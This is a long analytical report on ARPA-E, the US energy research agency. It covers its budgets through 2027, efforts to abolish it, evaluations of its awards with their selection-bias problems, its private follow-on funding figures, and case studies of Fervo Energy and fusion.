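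The table shows what presidents requested for ARPA-E, what Congress authorized and what it appropriated. The amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and cover the whole agency, including running costs and the SCALEUP awards for larger tests. The combined sum for 2011 and 2012 comes from Roll Call. *Federal Energy RD&D* (Cunliff and Nguyen, 2021), a briefing for the think tank ITIF, gives the appropriations for 2016 to 2018 and the authorizations from 2021. Appropriations since 2019 come from the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026).

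| Fiscal year | President's request | Authorized | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | nothing | no fixed sum | 15, plus 400 in the stimulus law |
| 2010 | | no fixed sum | nothing |
| 2011 and 2012 | 300 for 2011 | | more than 450 in total |
| 2013 to 2015 | | | below 300 a year |
| 2016 | | | 291 |
| 2017 | | | 305 |
| 2018 | abolition | | 353 |
| 2019 | abolition | | 366 |
| 2020 | abolition | | 425 |
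| 2021 | abolition | 435 | 427 |
| 2022 | 500 | 500 | 450 |
| 2023 | | 575 | 470 |
| 2024 | | 662 | 460 |
| 2025 | | 761 | 460 |
| 2026 | 200 | | 350 |
| 2027 | 200 | | no final law yet; 300 in the House committee's bill |

Inflation widens the gap, because $1 billion in 2005 is worth about $1.6 billion in 2026 prices. The 2026 appropriation was 22 percent of that. The academies' committee wanted ARPA-E to start at $300 million, or about $480 million in 2026 prices, and then grow. Adjusted for inflation, the agency's budget was only slightly above that starting level at its peak in 2023 and about a quarter below it in 2026.

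### Why one bad year could do lasting damage

Bart Gordon had left Congress by 2012 and worked for a law and lobbying firm with energy and technology clients. He still worried about ARPA-E, which he had helped create. "You have one bad year and you lose the people," he told Roll Call, adding that without them the program would disappear.

He had a point, because ARPA-E has few staff and they do not stay long. The Department of Energy's budget justification for fiscal year 2026 lists 67 full-time positions at the agency in 2025, including 13 filled by people on loan from other institutions. If 15 of the 67 are program directors on three-year terms, about five leave in a normal year. If good candidates then stay away for a year because they think the agency may close, it loses a third of its directors and the programs their successors would have designed. Waiting a year for a better budget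 is also harder for someone who has left a university or a company for a three-year term than for a career civil servant.

A bad budget year mostly harms future programs because projects already under way keep their funding, so the damage may not show in the agency's results for some time.

ARPA-E narrowly avoided a setback in 2010, when Congress barely passed a bill renewing the America COMPETES Act, after cutting the amounts it authorized. Republicans then took control of the House and began examining the agency's record. In January 2012, a report for a House oversight subcommittee listed award winners that had earlier raised private money for similar technology. Some of these companies said openly that they planned to combine the federal award with venture capital.

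Arun Majumdar, the agency's director, replied that investors had paid only for the companies' low-risk ideas. He said ARPA-E had "never funded any idea that has been funded by the private sector". That is hard to prove, especially when a company works on several versions of one technology. But earlier private investment does not show that an ARPA-E award was wasted, since investors may have been willing to fund only the safe version. That spring, House Republicans proposed $200 million for ARPA-E for fiscal year 2013, well below what the Obama administration wanted.

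### Four proposals to close the agency

The first Trump administration proposed abolishing ARPA-E in each of its four budgets, for fiscal years 2018 to 2021. It argued that private companies were better placed to pay for such research, much as the Bush administration had in 2007. Congress refused each time and raised the agency's appropriation from $305 million in 2017 to $427 million in 2021, a 40 percent increase. Republicans controlled both chambers when Congress settled the first two of those budgets, so Democratic opposition to the president cannot fully explain the refusals.

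The administration also tried to block money that Congress had already provided. In 2017 the Department of Energy withheld $91 million of ARPA-E's funds because the president's budget proposed to cancel them. In December, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the department had broken the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under that law, a president who wants to cancel an appropriation must send Congress a special message, and may then withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers it. A proposal in the yearly budget request does not meet this requirement.

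The department had released the money by the time of the finding, so ARPA-E did not lose it. But a program director can spend a good part of a three-year term waiting for permission to start a program. An administration can therefore do some of the damage Gordon feared without persuading Congress to cut anything. The Accountability Office can expose such withholding only after it has begun.

### The Energy Act of 2020

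In December 2020, ten months after proposing to abolish ARPA-E for the fourth time, Trump signed the Energy Act of 2020, which renewed the agency. The act was part of a much larger spending law, so his signature is little evidence of his view of ARPA-E. In the act, Congress also ordered the National Academies review of ARPA-E that came out in August 2026.

According to Cunliff and Nguyen, Congress widened the agency's goals to include lowering emissions, improving energy efficiency, managing radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel, and improving energy infrastructure. The 2007 law had already listed emissions and efficiency, so only the nuclear waste and infrastructure goals were new. Republicans could support both more easily than climate policy.

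The act authorized $435 million for 2021, rising by about 15 percent a year to $761 million for 2025. Congress appropriated almost the full amount in the first year but only 60 percent in the last. Over the five years the agency received $2.27 billion of the $2.93 billion authorized.

Presidential support helped ARPA-E less than advocates might have expected. For 2022 the Biden administration requested $500 million for ARPA-E and $200 million for ARPA-C, a proposed sister agency that would have worked on climate adaptation and resilience. Although Democrats controlled both chambers, Congress gave ARPA-E $450 million and did not fund ARPA-C. ARPA-E's budget rose by $23 million that year, less than the $59 million increase it received in 2020, when President Trump wanted to close the agency.

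Cunliff and Nguyen wanted Congress to raise the budget to $1 billion by 2025, the old target of the academies' committee. To make the budget more stable, they also revived the idea of funding ARPA-E with part of the government's oil and gas revenue from federal land, this time through a trust fund. Congress has not adopted either proposal.

### The cuts of 2026 and 2027

In 2025 the second Trump administration instead requested $200 million for ARPA-E for fiscal year 2026, down from $460 million, and called this "a fiscally responsible level". Running costs would have stayed at $40 million while money for projects fell from $420 million to $160 million, raising running costs from 9 percent of the budget to 20 percent. The department expected to need up to 58 staff instead of 67. ARPA-E would therefore have kept most of the people whose loss Gordon feared, but they would have had much less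 to spend.

In July 2025 a House subcommittee proposed $350 million for ARPA-E, according to Hill Heat's *Markup of FY26 Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Bill* (2025). Holt and Normand confirm that the final law provided that amount. It cut ARPA-E's budget by 24 percent, the agency's first large cut in at least a decade.

In the same law, new funding for nuclear energy and the Office of Science stayed about level, while new funding for the efficiency and renewables office fell 44 percent. Legislators seem to have treated ARPA-E as falling between basic science, which both parties protect, and renewable energy, which the administration opposes.

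For fiscal year 2027 the administration again requested $200 million for ARPA-E, 43 percent less than the agency was receiving. The House Appropriations Committee took up its bill on 20 May 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Energy and Water Development* (2026), and proposed $300 million. If that becomes law, the agency's budget will have fallen 35 percent in two years.

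Both House figures are slightly above the midpoint between the president's request and the previous year's appropriation. This suggests, though from only two cases, that appropriators bargained from the president's request. If so, requesting a deep cut worked better for the administration than requesting abolition, because members could reject abolition without negotiating over the amount. But the second administration also faced a different Congress with different budget limits, which may explain the results just as well.

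The House planned to debate the 2027 bill in June (Picon 2026, *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills*). Senate appropriators were still stuck in July (Picon 2026, *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate*), and neither chamber had passed its bill by late November. Fleischmann said in October that he expected Congress to pass a final version before the stopgap law expires on 11 December (Defense Daily). Until then, ARPA-E's funding stays near its 2026 level.

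### Who defended the agency

Universities, scientific societies and companies lobbied for ARPA-E openly. In June 2025, 34 organizations used the Energy Sciences Coalition's *Statement in Support of ARPA-E* (2025) to ask Congress for $500 million for 2026. They included seven universities, two university associations and eleven technology companies, but no oil company, electric utility or large equipment maker. Many signatories had a direct interest, since universities and young technology companies receive much of ARPA-E's money. One of the coalition's co-chairs worked at Michigan State University and the other at Lewis-Burke, a Washington lobbying firm with many university clients. Universities and societies usually pay for lobbying from their own budgets and membership dues, so the coalition probably did not depend on foundations.

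In 2017, the year of the first proposal to abolish ARPA-E, the American Energy Innovation Council, which had started with foundation money, repeated its request for $1 billion. Conservative clean energy groups also supported the agency, including ClearPath, which began with money from Jay Faison, a North Carolina businessman. Philanthropy therefore paid for part of the agency's defense. ClearPath could make the case to Republicans who distrusted environmental groups.

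The best evidence of influence concerns Senator Lamar Alexander, one of the agency's original Republican sponsors. From 2015 until he retired at the start of 2021, he chaired the Senate subcommittee that writes the energy spending bill. All four attempts to abolish the agency came during those years, and its budget rose each time. In 2012 he said ARPA-E could be a great success even if it did not do nearly as well as DARPA. He had supported the agency for so long that later campaigns can hardly have won him over, though they may have helped him persuade colleagues.

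Alexander was only part of the reason for the increases. Congress also had more money to spend in those years, and it kept raising the budget for two years after he left. But the first large cut came after his retirement, when the president's party controlled both chambers, as it had in 2017 and 2018.

The advocacy groups are harder to link to the outcome. The House subcommittee set its figure at $350 million about six weeks after the Energy Sciences Coalition's statement, $150 million less than the coalition wanted. Holland & Knight reported that Democrats attacked the proposed 2027 cut when Energy Secretary Chris Wright testified in April 2026, arguing that it would raise energy costs in the long run. They might well have done so without prompting from the groups. The center-left think tank Third Way criticized the House bill for 2027 as a setback for energy innovation, and its *Five Takeaways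 for the Energy Sector* notes that the bill left committee without bipartisan support.

Congress also saved programs unrelated to energy research. For 2026 the administration wanted to close most of the federal regional development commissions and sell the Northeast heating oil reserve. Holt and Normand report that Congress kept the reserve and gave the commissions 1 percent more than the year before. Appropriators often keep small programs that a president wants to end, so ARPA-E might have survived without an organized defense. It also lost a quarter of its budget while these programs lost nothing. The budget figures cannot show whether its defenders prevented a deeper cut.

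### From climate to energy dominance

The Trump administration also changed the kind of research it wanted from ARPA-E. In its 2022 request, the Biden administration had planned work on better batteries, new approaches to fusion, and building materials that absorb at least as much carbon as their production releases. In its 2026 request, the Trump administration said the agency would help restore "U.S. energy dominance through firm, baseload power", by which it meant electricity available around the clock, such as power from nuclear, gas or coal plants. The agency's budget justification does not mention climate change or greenhouse gas emissions.

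The agency's defenders adopted similar language. The Energy Sciences Coalition told Congress that more money for ARPA-E would help ensure American energy dominance. It described sensors that find methane leaks as useful to the oil and gas industry, without mentioning that methane warms the climate. In the House Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), House Republicans described their spending bill as a way to "unleash American energy dominance". The shared phrase made it easier for Republicans to support ARPA-E but did not prevent the cut.

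The 2026 request kept the ARPA model on paper. Program directors would still have "significant autonomy", programs would still have milestones and last about three years, and advisers would still help teams sell their technology. But the request included at most four new focused calls for proposals, while the 2022 request had included fifteen new funding announcements and two and a half times as much money. Directors also have less freedom to look for neglected ideas if the department has already decided that those ideas should produce firm power. Cunliff and Nguyen had warned in 2021 against letting the department exert more control over the agency, though their concern was its independence in general.

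ARPA-E's aims have changed less than the new language suggests. The agency began as a proposal in a report on American competitiveness, and Gordon's first bill aimed to reduce energy imports. Much of its work can serve both energy supply and climate goals. A cheaper reactor or a better way to drill for geothermal heat provides firm power and also cuts emissions if it replaces coal.

Wind and solar power are more likely to lose funding, because they do not produce electricity around the clock. Batteries could gain or lose, since they can store solar power for the night, but the administration could also see them as support for an industry it opposes. Dropping climate as a goal also removes unpriced pollution as a reason for public funding and leaves only knowledge spillovers. Research that mainly reduces emissions needs public money more than research on firm power does, because buyers already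 pay for electricity that is available at night. Reducing emissions is still one of the agency's legal goals, so a later administration could return to that work without a new law.

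## What evaluations of ARPA-E found, 2017–2026

Three evaluations have examined what ARPA-E's awards produced. The National Academies published two, in 2017 and 2026, and university researchers published the other in 2020. All three found that recipients of ARPA-E funding patented more than those without it. It is much harder to tell whether the funding caused this, and harder still to tell whether the results were worth the cost.

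### ARPA-E against other energy grants

Congress required the first evaluation, which covers ARPA-E's first six years. The Department of Energy paid for it together with the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder of research, as the National Academies disclosed. The committee had to judge whether the agency was on its way to meeting its legal goals, such as lower energy imports and emissions. It studied agency records, talked to staff and award winners, and wrote case studies. It also asked its consultant, Anna Goldstein, to compare ARPA-E's awards with those of the Office of Science and the department's efficiency and renewables office. She left out projects led by national laboratories. The National Academies reported these results:

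| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | Efficiency and renewables office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one publication | 44 percent | 27 percent | 18 percent |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| Award money per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

ARPA-E's awards were larger and slightly longer than those of the Office of Science. After Goldstein adjusted for these differences, the type of recipient and the year, award winners from the two agencies published at the same rate. ARPA-E's award winners were still three times as likely to publish as the efficiency office's, and had three times the odds of obtaining a patent. ARPA-E's projects were also more likely to produce a patent that later patents cited.

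The comparison is limited because these offices have different jobs. The Office of Science pays for basic research, so a low patent count there doesn't indicate failure. The efficiency office tends to fund later-stage work, which gives researchers less to publish. ARPA-E encourages its teams to patent. The figures show that ARPA-E, a young agency taking unusual risks, produced at least as much visible research per award as the other two offices, but not that moving a dollar from either office to ARPA-E would have done more good.

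The patent figures were also early, since ARPA-E projects took four years on average to obtain a patent and most were less than four years old. ITIF (2018) reported in July that projects had averaged 0.52 patents and 2.42 publications each.

Results varied a good deal within ARPA-E. In a program for electric-car batteries, 60 percent of projects had a patent, while most programs had none yet. Established companies had fewer patents, publications and outside investments than universities or startups. The committee doubted that this meant they had done worse, since a large company can keep an invention secret and pay for its development itself. Projects with several partners did better, but this may be because strong teams find partners more easily.

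The committee had no comparison group for follow-on funding, meaning money raised after the award. About a quarter of the teams or technologies had received it, some of it from other government programs. ARPA-E announced in 2016 that 45 projects had raised more than $1.25 billion from private sources and that 36 had led to new companies.

One case study examined 14 projects ARPA-E had funded on semiconductor materials that could switch high voltages while wasting less energy than silicon. The committee approved of the mix of projects and noted that the agency had cancelled two within two years. But the study also found a weakness that patent counts would not show: most large manufacturers had not taken part, so few companies were ready to make the devices if the research succeeded.

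The committee considered it too early to say whether ARPA-E had changed the energy industry, because a new energy technology typically needs several decades to get from discovery to wide use. As an illustration, the committee plotted how much information different storage technologies held per dollar. Magnetic tape and disks did not overtake printed paper until the mid-1990s, after more than 40 years of development, and nobody could have been sure from the early figures that they would. The committee also did not weigh the agency's benefits against its cost, because the data did not exist.

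The National Academies' assessment concluded overall that ARPA-E "is not failing and is not in need of reform". The committee cautioned that an assessment of such an agency after six years cannot reach strong conclusions unless the agency is doing very badly. A mediocre agency could therefore have received much the same verdict. The committee urged ARPA-E to track its award winners for at least ten years after their funding ended, so that a later evaluation could reach firmer conclusions.

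### Startups with and without an award

Goldstein and three other researchers then studied startups, whose results appear sooner than those of an entire industry. The European Union's research program and a private grant paid for the work, according to Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues' shorter article about it, *Startups supported by ARPA-E were more innovative than others*. This was the only one of the three evaluations that received no money from the Department of Energy.

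The main study, *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020), covered 1,287 American companies founded between 2005 and 2010 to develop cleaner technology. Twenty-five had won ARPA-E awards in fiscal year 2010, when the agency had 60 award winners of all kinds, according to Physics Today. The others were startups that ARPA-E had turned down, startups with grants from the efficiency office, and a large group that fit neither description.

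ARPA-E does not normally name the applicants it rejects, but it had posted a list of 100 unfunded projects that it considered promising, out of 565 rejected applications, to help the applicants find other backers. The rejected startups in the study came from this list, so they were probably better than the average rejected applicant.

The researchers accounted for each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. They then repeated the analysis with 238 companies that matched closely on these points, including 23 of the 25 with ARPA-E awards. The table shows the results for the matched companies.

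| Outcome | ARPA-E startups, compared with other cleantech startups | Rejected applicants, compared with other cleantech startups |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed 2011–2014 | about twice as many | no clear difference |
| Venture capital raised 2011–2017 | no clear difference | about a tenth as much |
| Sale of the company or stock market listing | no clear difference | less likely |
| Survival to the end of 2019 | no clear difference | less likely |

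The most certain finding is about patents. ARPA-E startups probably filed 1.5 to 3.2 times as many as similar companies, while startups with grants from the efficiency office had no such lead. The lead over rejected applicants is less certain because it varies with the sample. The published estimates imply that ARPA-E startups filed 3.7 times as many patents as rejected applicants among the matched companies, but only about 1.4 times as many in the full sample.

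Among the ARPA-E startups, 52 percent raised venture capital after 2010, compared with 40 percent of the large group without awards. With only 25 ARPA-E startups, that gap could be due to chance. The estimates are compatible with ARPA-E startups raising anything from 30 percent less than similar companies to five times as much, so they do not show that the awards failed to attract investors. Goldstein and colleagues call the result tentative.

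It does cast doubt on an earlier claim by ITIF (2017) that firms with ARPA-E money "raise more private capital than other clean energy startup firms". More than half of the 25 startups had already raised venture capital before their awards, so a comparison that ignores earlier funding partly measures how attractive the companies already were to investors.

### How selection can look like success

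When an agency picks the best applicants, they will probably do better than the rest even if the funding has no effect, a problem economists call selection bias.

Suppose 100 companies apply for 50 awards. Half are strong and have a 40 percent chance of raising private capital, and half are weak and have a 10 percent chance. An award doesn't change these chances. If the agency judges well and funds 40 strong companies and 10 weak ones, 17 of its 50 winners will raise capital, compared with 8 of the 50 companies it rejected. The awards will appear to have doubled the success rate, although they had no effect.

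Controls for earlier patents and investment remove part of this bias, but a program director who reads a proposal and meets the team knows much more than a database records. Goldstein and colleagues therefore could not say how much of the patent lead ARPA-E had caused. They give several reasons to doubt that selection explains all of it. The rejected applicants in their study were good ones, and ARPA-E says it looks for risky ideas rather than safe companies. Investment firms had also told the Government Accountability Office that they generally avoid unproven technology. One public company said its managers required a return of at least 20 percent a year, which ARPA-E projects would not have met.

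But an award of a few million dollars is unlikely to explain the whole gap in venture capital. The estimates imply that ARPA-E startups raised about four times as much as rejected applicants in the full sample and about eighteen times as much among the matched companies. Rejected startups also had to agree to appear on ARPA-E's public list, and those that did may have been the ones having the most trouble finding money.

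A better method is to compare applicants who barely won with applicants who barely lost. If an agency ranks 100 applicants and can afford 50 grants, the companies ranked 50th and 51st are probably about equally good. A large difference between such companies later on is probably due to the grant.

In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) used officials' rankings of the applicants in each competition to estimate the effects of the Department of Energy's small-business research grants. She found that a first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10 percent to 19 percent. It also increased patents and revenue. She argues that the money pays for a prototype, which lets the company find out whether its idea works. Larger second grants, of about $1 million, had no such effect on venture capital.

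Howell's study is good evidence that a public energy grant can attract private money that would not otherwise have come. It is weaker evidence about ARPA-E, whose awards are many times larger than the grants she studied and often go to companies that already have investors. Goldstein and colleagues looked for startups that had small-business grants and resembled the ARPA-E winners, and found only five.

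They also found that startups with small-business grants patented at about half the rate of other cleantech startups. Howell's comparison with near misses shows that the grants helped even so, which means the companies that applied for them must have differed from the rest in other ways. ARPA-E's applicants may differ too. If they work on unusually risky or expensive technology, winners that only keep up with other startups may have gained a lot from their awards.

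Nobody can repeat Howell's test exactly at ARPA-E, because its program directors treat reviewers' scores as advice, so no clear score cutoff separates winners from losers. The agency could run a similar test by drawing lots among proposals that a director considers equally good.

### The 2026 evaluation

Congress had allowed the committee for the second National Academies evaluation to recommend closing ARPA-E, but on 20 August 2026 the committee advised Congress to keep funding the agency reliably. The committee found that companies with ARPA-E awards later had more patents and more follow-on funding than companies that had applied unsuccessfully, according to the academies' news release, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026).

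This finding is consistent with the 2020 study. The 2026 committee compared winners with unsuccessful applicants, and Goldstein and colleagues had also found that winners had a large lead in venture capital over that group. They found no clear lead when they compared winners with similar startups that had not applied. Comparing winners with unsuccessful applicants could overstate the awards' effect, because those applicants may have had weaker ideas, while comparing them with companies that never applied could understate it, because those companies may have had safer products.

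The studies also cover different periods and different kinds of money. Goldstein and colleagues counted the venture capital that one year's startups had raised by 2017. The agency had many more award winners by 2026, and the older ones had more time to raise money. ARPA-E counts commercial funding of every kind, so a company that grows with money from an industrial partner is a success by the agency's measure but not by a count of venture capital.

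Lowry's release describes ARPA-E as increasing the likelihood of private investment, but it does not give the size of either lead or explain how the committee dealt with selection bias. A lead over rejected applicants is not enough to support that claim without a near-miss comparison or something similar. Howell's results make such an effect plausible, but it could be much smaller than the gap between the two groups.

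The committee was less satisfied with the agency's hiring. ARPA-E increasingly recruits program directors who are late in their careers or come from national laboratories. It recruits fewer who have worked only in industry, a group that made up about a third of directors in the 2017 assessment. A large majority of directors have never had a role at a startup. The committee wanted directors with a wider range of ages and backgrounds, and performance measures that reward risk.

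The shift could matter because a director from a national laboratory may know little about what investors or manufacturers need. But a director near retirement has less reason to worry about the next job and may take more risks. The committee's concern is reasonable, though the hiring figures alone do not show that the newer directors chose worse projects.

The committee also thought ARPA-E no longer needed to focus on solar panels and electric-car batteries, which have become cheap. Grist reported that the committee suggested harder problems instead, such as nuclear fusion, storing energy from summer to winter, and making steel and cement without carbon emissions.

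ARPA-E paid for this evaluation of itself, according to the National Academies' web page for the project. Two committee members also had declared conflicts of interest. Héctor Abruña advises an investment firm that has backed companies with ARPA-E funding, and research in his laboratory led to three startups in fields the agency supports. Karma Sawyer, a former ARPA-E employee, oversees national laboratory staff who have ARPA-E funding. The academies allow such appointments if they disclose the conflict and consider it unavoidable. In both cases they said they needed the member's experience.

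None of this shows that the committee's findings were wrong. Most of its members had no declared conflict, and Congress, not ARPA-E, had asked for the study. But people who know the agency well tend to have worked for it, received its money or invested in companies it funded, which is a reason to give more weight to the committee's data than to its praise.

### Benefits to other companies

Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones also misses knowledge spillovers, which can make a good program look useless. If an ARPA-E startup publishes a better way to build a battery and its competitors copy it, they all improve and the gap between them shrinks.

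In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (2022), Myers and Lanahan measured how much patenting by others resulted from the Department of Energy's small-business grants. Some states add their own money when a local company wins a federal grant, so some fields of technology received more money than others for reasons that had little to do with how promising they were. Myers and Lanahan checked whether patenting then rose in and around those fields. They estimated that for every patent by a grant recipient, others produced three more. About 60 percent of these spillovers stayed in the United States, and many were in fields quite different from the grant's own.

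If ARPA-E's spillovers are similar, a count of its winners' own patents misses most of the inventions it helped bring about. But they could well differ, because ARPA-E chooses subjects that others neglect. Its spillovers may be smaller if fewer companies are nearby to learn from the results, or larger if a success opens up a field that nobody had considered worth entering.

The 2026 committee also tried to measure this. Grist reported that around 40 percent of awards led to "crowding in", with other companies joining a field after a startup had shown that a technology could work. C3 Solutions' *ARPA-E* (2026), a paper by an advocacy group that supports the agency, describes the measure more precisely as whether later patents clustered around the technology that an award had funded. They clustered significantly after about 40 percent of awards, while just over half of awards were followed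 by no significant change.

The 40 percent figure measures patents near an award, which the award may not have attracted. ARPA-E's directors spend months looking for subjects that are about to become important, and if they do this well, patents will follow whether or not the agency funds anything. Battery research, for example, would have grown after 2010 even without ARPA-E, because carmakers needed better batteries. A comparison with the technologies in rejected proposals would help test this. If patents had also clustered around 35 percent of those technologies, ARPA-E would explain very little of the growth. A figure of 10 percent would make the case for an effect much stronger.

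Myers and Lanahan used funding differences that were largely unrelated to a technology's prospects, so their estimate is better evidence of the effect of funding, but it applies to a program other than ARPA-E.

### What the $15.2 billion counts

ARPA-E's supporters usually cite a simpler figure, the $3.60 in private money that the agency's projects had attracted for every public dollar by early 2026 ($15.2 billion after $4.2 billion in awards). The award total is reliable, since the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026), in an audit of the agency's rules on domestic manufacturing, put it at $4.21 billion for more than 1,700 projects.

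ARPA-E's director, Prochaska (2026), wrote in *Unlocking the next source of US energy dominance* that all of the private money went to nearly 270 projects, about 16 percent of all projects. They raised an average of some $56 million each. An agency that bets on a few large successes should expect this pattern, but it means that the ratio describes a small number of companies and not the typical project.

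Published totals differ mostly because they come from different dates. The table combines figures from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a 2024 ARPA-E fact sheet, the Association of American Universities, Prochaska and C3 Solutions. The Bipartisan Policy Center's figures are undated but probably come from the late 2010s. Amounts are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Date | Awards | Projects | Private follow-on funding | Projects with such funding | Patents | Private dollars per public dollar |
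|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2010s | 2.0 | more than 800 | 2.9 | 145 | 346 | about 1.5 |
| January 2024 | 3.68 | more than 1,500 | 11.8 | | 1,073 | 3.2 |
| Early 2026 | 4.21 | more than 1,700 | 15.2 | nearly 270 | 1,240 | 3.6 |
| September 2026 | 4.3 | more than 1,750 | nearly 20 | 293 | | about 4.6 |

The ratio has tripled, though what ARPA-E does for a project has not changed. Companies that won awards years ago keep raising money, and each new investment counts toward the total. A few deals can also change the total substantially. In an earlier count by AAU, 258 projects had attracted nearly $15 billion. A dozen more projects then added very little, but between early 2026 and September the total rose by almost $5 billion while the number of projects grew by about 25.

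Press reports on the 2026 evaluation give conflicting figures. Hiar (2026), in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*, attributes $15.2 billion in funding to the 173 companies formed with the agency's help. Prochaska attributes it to the nearly 270 projects, many of which were at companies that already existed. Grist reports more than $20 billion and more than 1,400 patents for the same evaluation. The patent figure is probably a later count. The funding figure may be one too, or it may include money from other government programs.

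ARPA-E defines follow-on funding broadly to include any commercial money "committed or received" after the award took effect, so the total can count promises that investors never keep. The agency separately reports the value of companies that have been sold or listed on the stock market, which was $22.3 billion for 36 companies in early 2026. Adding the two figures would count some money twice, because cash from investors raises a company's value.

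Even a perfect count would not show how much of the $15.2 billion the awards caused, because the published ratio of 3.6 includes any money the companies would have raised anyway. If they would have raised 80 percent of the total without the awards, the awards brought in about $3 billion, or 70 cents per public dollar. If they would have raised only 20 percent, the awards brought in about $12 billion, or $2.90 per public dollar.

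Prochaska credits ARPA-E with the growth of commercial fusion, in which the agency has invested $134 million since 2014. He writes that this "spurred $1.5 billion in private investment" and that the agency "catalyzed the commercial fusion industry". He also reports that American fusion companies have raised about $7 billion, so he attributes only a little over a fifth of the total to ARPA-E, and investors may have had other reasons for providing that share. The growth in investment does not prove that early public money gave the field credibility, though it may well have.

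Private investment is also a cost. If investors put $500 million into a battery company and it fails, they have lost $500 million of steel, labor and engineering time that could have gone elsewhere, but the ratio still counts the investment as a success. The public benefits from cheaper energy, less pollution and useful knowledge, and follow-on funding is at best an early sign that some of these may come.

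ARPA-E has good reasons to advertise investments and patents, since it has to defend its budget every year and critics can turn a failed project into a scandal. The 2026 committee asked it to measure its wider effects better and to say more about what it learned from projects that missed their milestones. In 2017, the academies had already asked for better tracking.

Not all projects without private money failed. Some are only a year or two old, some were at universities and produced knowledge, and large companies may have used the results of others. But outsiders, including other researchers, cannot tell these projects from ones that did not work. Researchers may therefore spend several years and a few million dollars on an approach that an ARPA-E team has already tried.

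## ARPA-E technologies followed from award to market

ARPA-E's supporters often make their case with a few well-known companies. AAU, for example, features Fervo Energy, a geothermal company, and Sila Nanotechnologies, which makes battery materials. Such companies are well known because they did well, so they cannot show how often ARPA-E succeeds or whether its results were worth the money. The agency has funded more than 1,700 projects and would have five or six successful companies to feature even if only one project in 300 succeeded. Adding famous failures helps only a little, because most failed projects end without press coverage. Famous cases are still useful for learning what an award paid for, who else contributed, and how much of the technology people now use.

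### Fervo and geothermal power

Ordinary geothermal plants need hot rock that already holds water and has cracks for it to flow through, and few places have all three. Fervo drills into hot rock, cracks it and pumps water through it. The heat drives turbines, and the company sends the cooled water back down. Much of the drilling and cracking technique comes from the oil and gas industry.

The table shows some of Fervo's funding. It leaves out several private rounds and a $2.9 million award for work on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The government award figures come from a tally by Sarah Frances Smith of the EFI Foundation.

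| Year | Source | Amount ($ million) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Department of Energy | 2.0 | Sealing off sections of a well |
| 2019 | ARPA-E | 1.2 | Fiber-optic tool for mapping cracks in the rock |
| 2020 | Department of Energy | 0.2 | Small research project |
| 2021 | Private investors | 28 | Moving from the laboratory to the field |
| 2022 | ARPA-E | 4.5 | Storing energy underground and varying the plant's output |
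| 2024 | Department of Energy | 25 | Demonstration wells and flow tests |
| 2025 | Private investors | 462 | Cape Station in Utah and other sites |
| 2026 | Banks | 421 | First phase of Cape Station |

A company cannot see the cracks it makes thousands of feet down, though they determine how much water reaches the well. The 2019 award funded a tool meant to show the shape of the cracks in detail, according to the agency's description, reprinted in ThinkGeoEnergy's *Firms receive $2m in funding on work on downhole tools*. The Department of Energy (2022) listed Winnemucca, Nevada, as a work site for the second award. Fervo's 3.5-megawatt pilot plant, which Google backed, opened in the same county in November 2023, according to Canary Media.

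Fervo went public in May 2026 and reached a market value of more than $10 billion (Fortune, 2026). Its first commercial plant, Cape Station, began sending power to the grid on 24 September (Blum, 2026). Six days later, the plant's first unit began commercial operation at 33 megawatts. Fervo Energy (2026) expects to add two more units of the same size by 1 January 2027 and another 400 megawatts in 2028.

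That is fast for a new energy technology, but the amount of power is still small. Running continuously, the first unit would produce about 0.3 terawatt-hours a year, or about 0.007 percent of the 4,157 terawatt-hours the United States used in 2024. All 500 megawatts would supply about 0.1 percent. Fervo lost $70.5 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Geothermal Power Firm Fervo Energy Files for IPO* (2026). The company's market value mostly reflects what investors expect it to build. Canary Media's *In global first, a next-gen geothermal plant goes live* lists high costs among the industry's remaining barriers.

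Fervo would probably exist without ARPA-E. The year before its first ARPA-E award, it had won a larger grant from another part of the Department of Energy. It had also worked with scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory through Cyclotron Road, a fellowship program for inventors. The first ARPA-E award may still have mattered a good deal, because $1.2 million is a large sum for a very small company. By the second award, investors had put in $28 million. The awards' most likely effect was to get Fervo better measurements sooner, though nobody has estimated how much time this saved.

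ARPA-E has since approved another Fervo project, to monitor small earthquakes at Cape Station. The Department of Energy (2026) reviewed the project in March. By then Fervo could raise hundreds of millions of dollars from investors and banks, so public money for the monitoring makes sense mainly if other geothermal companies can use the results.

Grist also counts the nuclear company X-energy among ARPA-E's successes, but ARPA-E provided only $5.3 million, or 0.4 percent, of the $1.28 billion in Department of Energy awards that Smith lists for the company. The department's nuclear office awarded X-energy $40 million in 2016, four years before ARPA-E funded it. X-energy is better evidence for large, sustained support of one technology than for ARPA-E's way of funding research.

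### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms in an extremely hot gas called plasma. Before 2014, most researchers either held a thin plasma in place with magnets or squeezed a very dense one for an instant. ARPA-E's first fusion program, ALPHA, funded work at densities between the two, in the hope that the machines would be cheaper. Three more programs followed, and by April 2026 the agency had spent about $134 million on fusion.

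In 2014 there were twelve fusion companies in the world. According to Prochaska, there are now more than 45, most of them started after 2017, and investors have put in $10 billion. The timing fits his claim that ARPA-E got the industry going. But by his own figures, the six American companies had already raised $382 million by 2014, so some investors were interested in fusion before ARPA-E was.

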